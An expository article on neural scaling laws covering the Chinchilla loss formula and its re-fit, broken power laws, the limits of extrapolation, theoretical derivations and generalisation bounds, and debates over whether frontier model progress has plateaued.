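As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens.

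### The formula and a worked example

The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the test loss in nats per token. Hoffmann and colleagues derive its form from the standard division of error. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^a is the approximation error of a network with N parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added because training takes a limited number of steps on a limited amount of text. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

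For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 0.163. Adding both to 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94 nats. The table repeats the calculation with ten times as many parameters and tokens, and again with a hundred times as many. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each row needs a hundred times the compute of the one above.

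| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The excess over the floor is 0.25, then 0.12, then 0.06, so it halves with each hundredfold increase in compute.

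The formula also gives the best way to divide compute between parameters N and tokens D. If C is the number of operations, D equals C/(6N), and substituting this leaves N as the only unknown. Setting the derivative to zero gives aA/N^a = bB/D^b. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this condition and shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). If a and b are nearly equal, the ratio barely changes with scale. With the best division, the excess loss falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), which is about C^(−0.15) with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

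### The re-fit and its successors

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to reproduce the third method. They did not have the original data, so they extracted it from a published chart in which the colour of each point encoded its loss. They recovered 245 runs and used 240. The published formula fitted these runs badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20, in line with the first two methods.

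They found two errors. The original paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. In addition, the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit, which Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed. The early stop also explained their very narrow confidence intervals, which would have required some 600,000 training runs. The re-fit restores the ratio of about 20 and changes the outlook for further scaling:

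| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter exponent a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data exponent b | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loss at Chinchilla's scale | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| A hundred times both | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Compute needed to halve the excess | about 90 times | about 50 times |

In the re-fit, the loss floor is higher and loss approaches it faster. At Chinchilla's scale, 0.16 nats of possible improvement remain instead of 0.25. The two sets of constants describe nearly the same runs, but this comparison doesn't establish how reliable either floor is.

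Later fits have kept the form of the equation. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits it to 54 runs on C4, a public collection of web text, and obtains a floor of 1.87 nats. It sets the two exponents equal, at 0.35. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to diffusion models, which generate text differently from ordinary language models. The optimal numbers of parameters and training tokens again grow equally with compute, but the best models use 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule prescribes.

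*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests whether a power law for loss needs a floor. It fits curves to the smaller models in Pythia, a public family of language models, and uses them to predict the loss of the larger ones. A power law without a floor predicts a loss 0.50 nats too low for the model with 12 billion parameters. Adding a floor reduces the average error on held-out models from 22% to 6% in one version of the family, and from 22% to 10% in the other. The loss curve therefore already bends away from a pure power law at sizes that researchers have trained.

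*Skaling* (2026) keeps Chinchilla's separate exponents but combines the size and data terms as Kaplan and colleagues do, instead of adding them. On one collection of runs, this reduces the error for the most distant predictions only slightly, from 2.46 to 2.32. When the fit uses fewer of those runs, the error drops from 9.82 to 1.57. The choice of formula therefore matters most when researchers have few runs to fit.

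### Diminishing returns without a plateau

Returns diminish in all of these experiments, whether the inputs are scaled together or one at a time. In the worked example, the first tenfold increase in parameters and tokens lowers the loss by 0.12 nats and the second by 0.06. But the loss keeps falling when both increase, and it has levelled off within the measured range only when network size or the amount of data was fixed.

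The formula cannot represent a reversal, because both of its variable terms can only fall as N and D grow. Its smooth downward curve is therefore partly an assumption, and the evidence against a reversal has to come from how well the formula fits the data. VC theory suggests a penalty of order √(N/D), which would depend on the ratio of tokens to parameters. That ratio ranged from below 0.4 to above 70 in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, so the penalty would have varied by a factor of more than 13. Omitting a term that varied this much should have produced large errors in the fit, but Besiroglu and colleagues found errors tightly concentrated around zero.

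The exceptions are the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded, which had the fewest tokens per parameter. Some of their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute, and the researchers could not explain why. A capacity penalty would be largest in these runs, but they were also very short for their model size, so the networks may not have had enough training steps. Even if limited capacity raised the losses, the effect appeared at less than a fiftieth of the tokens per parameter that developers would choose.

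The generalisation gap, the subject of the VC theorems, hardly enters into these experiments because Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than most runs could use, so a network usually trained on each passage only once. Its loss on a new batch, measured before it learned from that batch, was therefore already a test loss. Limited data still raises the loss, through the term B/D^b, but without creating a large gap between the losses on familiar and unfamiliar text.

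The loss formula plateaus at E, the irreducible loss, so this plateau does not come from limited capacity. No run reached it, and Chinchilla was still 0.16 to 0.25 nats above it by either set of constants.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a much less favourable conclusion from the same curves in his Forethought essay. On Kaplan and colleagues' compute graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute increases a millionfold. If accuracy is one divided by loss, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th and parameters as the 13th. Ord points out that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew so fast. He describes the scaling laws as smooth and long-lasting, but considers them evidence of poor scaling.

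The exponent of 20 depends on measuring loss from zero. If the floor is 1.69 nats, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 3. Halving the excess over the floor takes 50 to 90 times as much compute, so compute grows roughly as the sixth power of the improvement rather than the 20th. Two halvings still take thousands of times as much compute. Ord adds that the curve in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper is worse than a power law because it bends on logarithmic axes, and a floor would produce such a bend.

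A common reply is that small changes in loss can bring large changes in ability. For example, the formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than 3%, and the re-fitted constants halve the difference. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions on MMLU correctly, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. The loss can mislead partly because it is an average per token. A reduction of 0.057 nats makes the correct next token about 6% more probable on average, which makes a correct passage of 1,000 tokens more than 10^24 times as probable.

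The comparison is not exact, because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mixture of text. More importantly, one example does not establish a rule for converting loss into ability. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* argues that even when researchers extrapolate a trend successfully, it is unclear how the trend translates into different behaviour. The reply therefore shows that reducing loss can be worthwhile even when each nat takes a lot of resources, but not that the next nat, or tenth of a nat, will be worth the resources it takes.

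Ord accepts part of this reply. He allows that practical and financial benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures, so each system could earn enough to pay for the next until something other than money ran short. He also distinguishes progress per unit of compute from progress per year. He cites Epoch AI estimates that, each year, training compute was growing fourfold and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. At fourfold growth, a hundredfold increase takes about 3.3 years, or less than two if the algorithmic gains are included. As long as budgets and datasets kept growing at that pace, the excess loss could halve every few years, even though each halving would cost far more than the last. Ord's paradox is therefore about cost and does not imply a ceiling.

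### Broken power laws

All of these forecasts assume that the exponent stays the same beyond the largest model measured. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula in which it can change. With a single change, or break, the formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the error or loss, x is the quantity that grows, and a is the final floor. (The letters a and b have different meanings here from those in the Chinchilla formula.) Well below x = d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent −c₀. Well above d, the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). The value of f sets how abruptly the change happens. A curve with several breaks has one such bracket for each.

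The same formula can represent faster progress, a plateau or a reversal, depending on c₁. After the break, the curve gets steeper if c₁ is positive, goes flat if c₁ equals −c₀, and rises if c₁ is lower still. Suppose a loss falls as x^(−0.1) until a sharp break at x = 1,000,000, and then stays at about 0.25. Measurements up to x = 100,000 would look like a pure power law and give no sign of the plateau.

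Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can fit almost any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so they judged it by how well it predicted results at larger scales. Its predictions were better than those of any of four simpler formulas on 69% of 72 image tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. It also reproduced double descent, which the simpler formulas cannot represent because each can only rise or only fall.

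The extra flexibility was less useful for the test loss of language models. Five of the 20 language tasks used transformers of fixed size trained on growing amounts of text. The broken law predicted best for three of these, and simpler formulas did better for the other two. Adding a constant to the pure power law helped much more, reducing the error by a factor of 10 to 20. Breaks are more common in scores on particular tasks than in test loss. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that many scaling curves stay flat near the starting performance before they begin to follow a power law.

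Caballero and colleagues also found a limit to their method. A transformer learning to add four-digit numbers began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well after the break. The same limit would apply to a break that slowed progress, so a straight line on logarithmic axes does not prove that the line will stay straight.

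### How far a fit can reach

Even without a break, extrapolation becomes unreliable with distance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula on the original DeepMind runs. The formula describes the runs with fixed compute budgets well, including the largest, when it is fitted to all of them. If it is fitted only to those that used less compute, it predicts the rest poorly, and its errors increase with the gap in compute. The largest of the predicted runs used 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit.

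One cause is that very different curves can fit the same data almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published series of training runs, including one from Llama 3. For each, they fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way and then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most pessimistic of these curves required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic to reach a given loss. Some of the spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard method had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But better optimisation does not remove the problem, because in an artificial example two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

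The ambiguity arises because a curve with a higher floor and a steeper approach looks much like one with a lower floor and a gentler approach, as in the two sets of Chinchilla constants. Since loss changes so slowly with compute, estimates that differ a hundredfold in compute can differ only modestly in loss. A developer who wants a rough estimate of the next model's loss can tolerate this, but it is a much bigger problem for anyone trying to infer where progress will end.

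Careful work can extend the range over which scaling laws hold. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. It reports, however, that with rigorous tuning the laws hold even for models with a few million parameters. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a May 2026 post by Will Held of Open Athena titled "Scaling laws that extrapolate 300× past the fit". One accurate forecast at that distance doesn't rule out the ambiguity Mlodozeniec and Frei describe, because some of the competing curves will be close to the truth.

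Forecasts of ability have a shorter range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses the results of models trained with less compute to predict how often a target model trained with more will solve the problems in a benchmark. When the target model has one attempt or a hundred attempts at each problem, the forecasts are reliable if the largest of the other models used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, that model must have used at least about a thirtieth. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), forecasting is difficult partly because small models all perform about equally badly on some tasks, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

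## Theories that derive scaling laws

Scaling experiments found no penalty for larger networks, but a fitted curve cannot explain why the penalty is missing or when it might appear. Lin and colleagues look for the explanation in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. They start from a conflict between two formulas. Let M be the number of parameters and N the number of training examples (the Chinchilla formula used N for parameters). The fitted laws add two terms to the irreducible error, one that falls as M grows and one that falls as N grows. A typical result in statistical learning theory has the form

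error = irreducible error + approximation error + bias + variance

Estimation error consists of bias and variance. Bias is the part that remains after averaging over many samples, because training does not reach the best function in the class. Variance comes from the particular sample drawn, including its noise. Approximation error falls with M and bias falls with N, so they can account for the two terms in the fitted law. Variance falls with N but rises with M, like the capacity penalty in VC theory, and the fitted law has no term for it.

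### Linear regression with one pass over the data

In Lin and colleagues' model, each input is a very long list of numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. The inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the i-th most variable direction has variance i^(−a), where a is greater than 1. These variances are the spectrum of the data. If a = 2, the tenth direction has a hundredth of the variance of the first.

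The learner's only inputs are M random mixtures of the directions, and it fits one weight to each. The weights start at zero, and the learner adjusts them after each example. It uses each of the N examples once, much as developers usually train language models on each passage once.

Lin and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the total error that match up to a constant factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the approximation error is M^(1−a). The variance is M/N until M reaches N^(1/a), and then stays at N^(1/a)/N. The bias is also N^(1/a)/N above that model size, and is at most the approximation error below it. The table gives orders of magnitude for a = 2 and 100 million examples.

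| Parameters | Approximation error | Bias | Variance | M/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^−3 | at most 10^−3 | 10^−5 | 10^−5 |
| 10^4 | 10^−4 | 10^−4 | 10^−4 | 10^−4 |
| 10^6 | 10^−6 | 10^−4 | 10^−4 | 10^−2 |
| 10^8 | 10^−8 | 10^−4 | 10^−4 | 1 |

The variance grows as M/N, the textbook formula, until the model has 10,000 parameters, the square root of N, and then stops growing. A model with 100 million parameters has about the same variance as one with 10,000. Under the textbook formula, its variance would be about as large as all the variation there is to predict.

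When M is large, the variance in Lin and colleagues' formula has the same order as the bias, and both are about 10^−4 in the table, although the paper describes the variance as strictly smaller in order than the other errors. Their explanation still holds because the variance no longer depends on M at that point, so anyone fitting a curve to the results would count it as part of the data term.

Their simulations agree with the theory. For a = 2 it predicts exponents of 1 for parameters and 0.5 for data, and the fitted values were 1.07 and 0.49. For a = 1.5 it predicts 0.5 and 0.33, and the fit gave 0.54 and 0.34.

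### Why the variance stops growing, and when it returns

The variance stops growing because training barely changes the weights in directions where the data hardly vary. Each example changes the weights in proportion to its inputs, so training learns the highly variable directions quickly and the rest slowly. With a step size near 1 and a = 2, N examples recover a share of about 1 − e^(−N/i²) of the true weight in direction i. For 100 million examples, the share is practically 100% in direction 1,000, 63% in direction 10,000 and 1% in direction 100,000. Weights that have barely moved from zero cannot have absorbed much noise. A single pass over the data therefore works like a penalty on large weights, an effect Lin and colleagues call implicit regularisation.

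Repeated passes weaken the effect, because the learner takes more steps without getting more examples. In a rough extension of the calculation, 100 passes over the same data let it learn about 100,000 directions instead of 10,000, which raises the variance of a large model from 10^−4 to 10^−3. The variance of a model with 10,000 parameters stays at about 10^−4, so the smaller model now does better, which is the reversal that VC theory suggests.

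Lin and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in language models. They point out that the simple scaling law failed in experiments that repeated text up to seven times, and they conjecture that a larger variance was the cause. Their theorem does not establish this, because it covers only one pass over the data.

The step size matters too. Lin and colleagues extend the theorem to tasks in which the contribution of direction i to the output falls as i^(−b), where b can differ from a. A larger b makes the task easier, because the output depends mostly on the first few directions. If a is 2, b is 2.5, N is 100 million and the step size is near 1, the error above the irreducible level is roughly M^(−1.5) + M/N for M up to 10,000 parameters. This error falls until M is about 2,000, more than triples by M = 10,000, and then stays level. Reducing the step size to about 0.025 removes the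 rise and keeps the error of large models close to the lowest value. So even with one pass, larger models can have higher error unless researchers tune the training procedure, as they do in careful scaling experiments.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to neural networks. The linear model uses M fixed random mixtures, while a deep network learns its features from the data. Lin and colleagues also assume Gaussian inputs and plain stochastic gradient descent, and they leave open whether the result holds for two-layer networks or for Adam, a common but more elaborate training method.

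The theory predicts that the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent, by a factor of *a* in the basic case. Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents for language models, 0.28 for data and 0.34 for parameters, fit this pattern if *a* is about 1.2 to 1.3. Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fitted exponents, 0.37 for data and 0.35 for parameters, do not, though they differ only slightly. The theory also implies that data should grow faster than model size as compute increases, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate.

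The power law depends on the spectrum. If the variances fall only slightly faster than 1/i, by a power of a logarithm, the error falls as a power of the logarithm of M, the number of parameters. In one such case, halving the part of the error that depends on size requires squaring the number of parameters, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. The curve still has no plateau, but in practice it would be hard to distinguish from one that does.

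### The dimension of the data

Lin and colleagues take the spectrum as given. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) try to explain where the exponent comes from. They start from the idea that data with many measured values may vary in only a few independent ways. A photograph of a mug has thousands of pixels, but if only the camera's two angles and the brightness change, three numbers determine the picture. The possible photographs then form a curved three-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all images. The number of independent directions on the surface is its intrinsic dimension, d.

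If a network divides this surface into small cells of width s and makes a separate simple approximation in each, it needs about s^(−d) cells. When the number of cells is proportional to the number of parameters, M, the width shrinks as M^(−1/d). A constant value in each cell leaves an error of order s, because a smooth function changes by about that much across the cell. A linear approximation leaves an error of order s². ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, so their squared error should be of order s⁴, or M^(−4/d).

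The same exponent applies to cross-entropy, once we subtract the irreducible loss, because small errors in the predicted probabilities raise the loss in proportion to their squares. Halving the excess loss therefore takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is twice as many if d is 4, 32 times if d is 20, and almost 10,000 times if d is 53.

To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan needed to measure d separately from the exponent. They used the distances from each data point to its nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest with a probability of about 2^(−d), which is 50% on a line and about 3% for d = 5. The distribution of the ratio of the two distances therefore gives an estimate of d. They applied the method to the activations of each network's last hidden layer (the values its units output), because the relevant surface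 depends on which features of the data matter for the task.

The theory fit synthetic tasks well. Sharma and Kaplan generated random "teacher" networks whose outputs depended on 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them with unlimited data. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4 divided by the scaling exponent. They also built teachers that added functions of separate groups of inputs. With two groups of three inputs, the data had about six dimensions, but the exponent was the one expected for three dimensions. The theory predicts this because a network can learn the two functions separately and add the results.

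The test was inconclusive for language. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the dimension measured in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was above 90. This is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is only a minimum exponent and tasks with a simpler structure can improve faster. But any measurement above 53 would have been consistent too, so the test could provide little support for the theory. The measurement method is also reliable only up to about 20 dimensions. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the measured dimension was about 7, which led Sharma and Kaplan to suggest that one number may not describe text well.

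The figure of 53 has a further problem. The theory concerns loss above the irreducible level, but Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent without allowing for such a floor. Later fits that include one give a parameter exponent of about 0.35, which implies a dimension of only 11 or 12, much further from 90. The minimum still holds, but the theory does not come close to predicting how quickly language models improve.

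Besides overfitting and the irreducible loss, Sharma and Kaplan suggest a more speculative way the power law could end. The surface may be thin in some directions, like a pancake, so that only very large networks can resolve its thickness. Its dimension d would then rise at some scale, and progress would slow. Before any such change, a high dimension makes progress slow but long-lasting, because the network size needed to reach a given loss grows exponentially with d.

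### Four kinds of scaling

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the theory to the amount of data. For N examples on a surface of dimension d, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as N^(−1/d). A smooth function cannot change much over a short distance, so the loss falls as a power of N whose exponent depends on d, just as it does with parameters. They call this scaling resolution-limited, and it occurs when the quantity being increased is the one limiting performance.

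When either data or network size becomes the bottleneck, increasing the other brings the loss toward a plateau. Bahri and colleagues show that the distance from the plateau should shrink as 1/dataset size if the data is growing, or as 1/width if the network is growing, whatever the task or architecture. They tested this with networks of about 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets, and with very wide networks on about 100 examples, and found exponents close to 1 throughout. In this regime, which they call variance-limited, ten times more data removes about 90% of the remaining distance to the plateau. The same increase in a resolution-limited regime with an exponent of 0.1 removes about 20%.

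The dimension of the data also helps explain the spectrum that Lin and colleagues assume. Very wide networks can behave like linear models with a fixed set of features. If those features vary smoothly over a surface of dimension d, the spectrum must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)) by a classical theorem, where t measures the smoothness of the features. A lower dimension therefore gives a steeper spectrum and faster progress.

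However, the exponent for data depends on more than the spectrum. In Bahri and colleagues' linear model, which has no noise and is trained to the best possible fit, error falls as 1/N when a = 2. In Lin and colleagues' model, which has noise and is trained in one pass, error falls only as 1/√N on data with the same spectrum.

In Bahri and colleagues' experiments with synthetic teachers, the exponents for both parameters and data were close to 4/d. They describe the relationship as less clear on standard image datasets, but they found signs that the inputs affect the data exponent more than the labels do. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it considerably.

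### Where the data's spectrum ends

A real dataset might have only a finite number of useful directions. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) ask what would happen to the scaling law if training went beyond them. They first find that the spectra of CIFAR-10 photographs and Wikipedia text each approximately follow a power law, up to the number of values per input or the number of examples, whichever is smaller.

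Passing the photographs through a layer of random ReLUs extended the power law beyond the 3,072 values in each image, while a linear layer did not. Networks can therefore create useful new features from the same inputs if there are enough examples to learn them from.

In their solvable model, data comes from a hidden space with K directions whose variances follow a power law. The learner fits weights to M random features of the data, using N examples and a penalty on large weights. With the best penalty, and with M and N both below K, the loss is approximately proportional to

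(1/M + 1/N)^α − 1/K^α

where α is the exponent of the spectrum minus 1. Suppose that M and N are equal and both far below K. Making M much larger while N stays fixed reduces the sum in the bracket by at most half, and doubling both M and N has the same effect. In this model, then, an enormous increase in parameters alone is worth no more than a doubling of parameters and data together.

The plateau in Maloney and colleagues' model comes from the smaller of M and N, which determines how much of the data's spectrum the learner can use. VC dimension cannot predict the plateau's height, because a linear yes/no classifier with M features has a VC dimension of about M on any data, while the loss in this model depends on α and therefore on the spectrum. If the data varies equally in all directions, there is no power law.

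Maloney and colleagues state in their abstract that the finite extent of the spectrum makes performance plateau, but their calculations show that progress does not stop when M and N exceed K, the true number of directions. If the labels have no noise, the loss then drops to zero because nothing is left to learn. If the labels are noisy, the loss above the irreducible level falls as 1/N, which is faster than before the end of the spectrum if α is below 1 and slower if α is above 1. Measured exponents for language are well below 1, so if the model applied to text, reaching the end of the spectrum would speed up progress. Nobody knows how large K is for language, and Maloney and colleagues suggest that experimenters try to measure it.

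They did find a plateau set by the data in a different experiment. They made synthetic inputs by compressing 10,000 hidden directions into far fewer values, then passed these inputs through a wide random ReLU layer. The loss stopped falling once the number of examples exceeded the number of input values, regardless of the number of ReLUs, because the compression had discarded information needed to predict the labels. But with real images of handwritten sevens and nines, the loss kept falling past that point. No network can recover relevant information that its inputs lack, so the resulting floor is part of the irreducible error.

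### Bounds for actual language models

All these theories replace the language model with something simpler. A generalisation bound can apply to the model itself, but VC bounds are vacuous at that scale. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) reports the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. These bounds use the compressed size of the trained model instead of the VC dimension, as does the bound that Wilson's defence of classical theory relies on.

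Lotfi and colleagues combined two restrictions on training to make the size small enough. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, limits the changes to each weight matrix to those that can be described with few numbers. Subspace compression describes those numbers with an even smaller set. The bound on the share of wrong top predictions was vacuous with LoRA alone, but not with both restrictions.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that compression bounds of this kind must treat whole documents as the independent examples. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the model has to be compressed by a factor of more than 100. The guarantee therefore covers a model that performs much worse than the one people want to use.

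Later work by Lotfi's group, which Finzi and colleagues build on, uses tokens as the examples without assuming that they are independent. For each training token, it keeps the preceding text fixed and considers redrawing that token from the true distribution. The token-wise generalisation gap is the difference between the expected loss on the redrawn tokens and the loss on the actual ones. A small gap shows that the model has not merely memorised which token followed each passage, but it does not show that the model will have a low test loss, which is measured on passages it has never seen.

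Finzi and colleagues' bound on the token-wise gap has four terms:

gap ≤ C ln V + √(2C) + S√C + rounding loss

C is the length of the trained model's description, in nats per training token, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. S measures how much the loss varies from token to token, relative to the loss expected under the model's own predictions. The rounding loss is the increase in training loss from rounding each parameter to a few bits. The term √(2C) accounts for a small adjustment to the predictions, which keeps any token from having a probability near zero and so a very large loss. Strictly, the bound applies to the rounded and adjusted model.

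Measuring how much the loss varies allows a better rate. Earlier token-level bounds depended on √C, while the largest term here depends on C, which is smaller than √C when C is below 1. The two VC rates, √(d/n) and d/n, differ in the same way and for a similar reason. When losses vary little, a sample average estimates the true average more accurately.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia models with at least 70 million parameters, at the point in training when each had been trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They rounded the parameters to 4 bits, which makes C equal to 4 ln 2/20, or 0.139. The table uses this value of C, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and their fitted formula for S, 0.27 + 8337·M^(−0.54).

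| Term, in nats per token | 100 million parameters | 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| √(2C) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| S√C | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The rounding loss adds a fraction of a nat and also falls with size. (The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, did not round properly, so Finzi and colleagues left it out.) The bound is far from vacuous, since guessing at random gives a loss of 10.8 nats, but it is loose. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound would allow the loss on redrawn tokens to be twice as high. About 2 nats of the bound stay the same at every size, because C depends only on the ratio of parameters to tokens and the number of bits. The improvement with scale mentioned in the paper's title comes from the smaller terms.

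For a bound's main terms to shrink too, larger models must need fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues argue that they do, using a thought experiment in which a sender transmits the training text to a receiver. Both start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each token using the network's current predictions, and then both train their networks on that token in the same way. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses during training, and the receiver ends up with both the text and the trained network. Encoding the text with the trained network from the start would take only that network's final loss per token. The difference between the two lengths is an estimate of how much information the network took from the data.

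For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, at about 600,000·√M bits. For a billion parameters, that is 19 bits per parameter, far more than the 4 bits needed to store each one directly. The two methods break even at around 20 billion parameters, and for a trillion the formula gives 0.6 bits per parameter. If the trend continued, the largest networks would use only a fraction of the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues' models could store. Capacity would become a poorer guide to how much networks could overfit as they grew, because larger networks would use a smaller share of their capacity.

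This argument is weaker than a proof, because the final loss gives only an estimate of the shortest possible encoding of the text. The bound on the gap also falls slowly. If the data term in the scaling law falls as N^(−0.37), as in Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fit, the bound falls only as about N^(−0.19). If the gap itself shrank that slowly, it would eventually outweigh the other reducible parts of the loss. Finzi and colleagues suspect that the slow rate comes from how they adjust the predictions, and that a better method would match the scaling law.

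Even then, the bound could not show that scaling will continue. The evidence that large models absorb little information per token is the shape of their training curves, and the prediction for larger models assumes that those curves will keep following the Chinchilla formula. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why the curves have this shape.

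## The record of frontier systems

The largest networks are commercial products, and their makers rarely publish parameter counts, training data or test loss, so outsiders mostly have to judge the returns to scale from each new model's benchmark scores.

### Claims of a wall

Gary Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) quotes the article's two main arguments. The first is that the measures that had improved with scale, such as predicting the next word, do not capture "genuine comprehension". The second is that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's Law, and may stop holding. Neither argument implies a level or date at which progress would stop.

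The claims of November 2024 were more specific and concerned pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict a huge body of text. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* collects the main reports. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in May that a model called Orion would probably be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Employees who tried the finished model found a much smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and one said it might not beat earlier models at coding. They blamed a shortage of high-quality text, and said that text generated by older models made Orion resemble those models.

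Reuters reported in the same week that Ilya Sutskever believed the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and left to start a rival company. Obsolete points out that his new company had much less money than its competitors and so stood to gain if people believed scaling had plateaued. Marcus treated the reports as proof, writing in *CONFIRMED* that large language models had reached the point of diminishing returns, as he had argued in April 2024.

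None of these reports included a measured loss or an amount of compute, so the employees' impressions could reflect a plateau, a shortfall from the predicted trend, or ordinary diminishing returns.

By February 2025, Marcus was arguing that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. One of his examples was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said it used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, but it still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. Marcus also doubted that the newest method, which gives a model more time to reason before it answers, would rescue the industry. He expected it to work in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data, but to work much less well on open-ended problems.

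### What the capability index shows

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single arbitrary scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for some leading models. The GPT-6 Astra score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A model's score can differ by about a point between editions of the index.

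| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
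| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | |

The sceptics had some grounds for their view in the spring of 2024. In the 13 months after GPT-4's release, the best score rose by only 1.4 points, less than the uncertainty in either measurement. But by November 2024 developers had already released the first reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. From then until September 2026 the best score rose by about 29 points, nearly three times the rise between GPT-4 and o1-mini.

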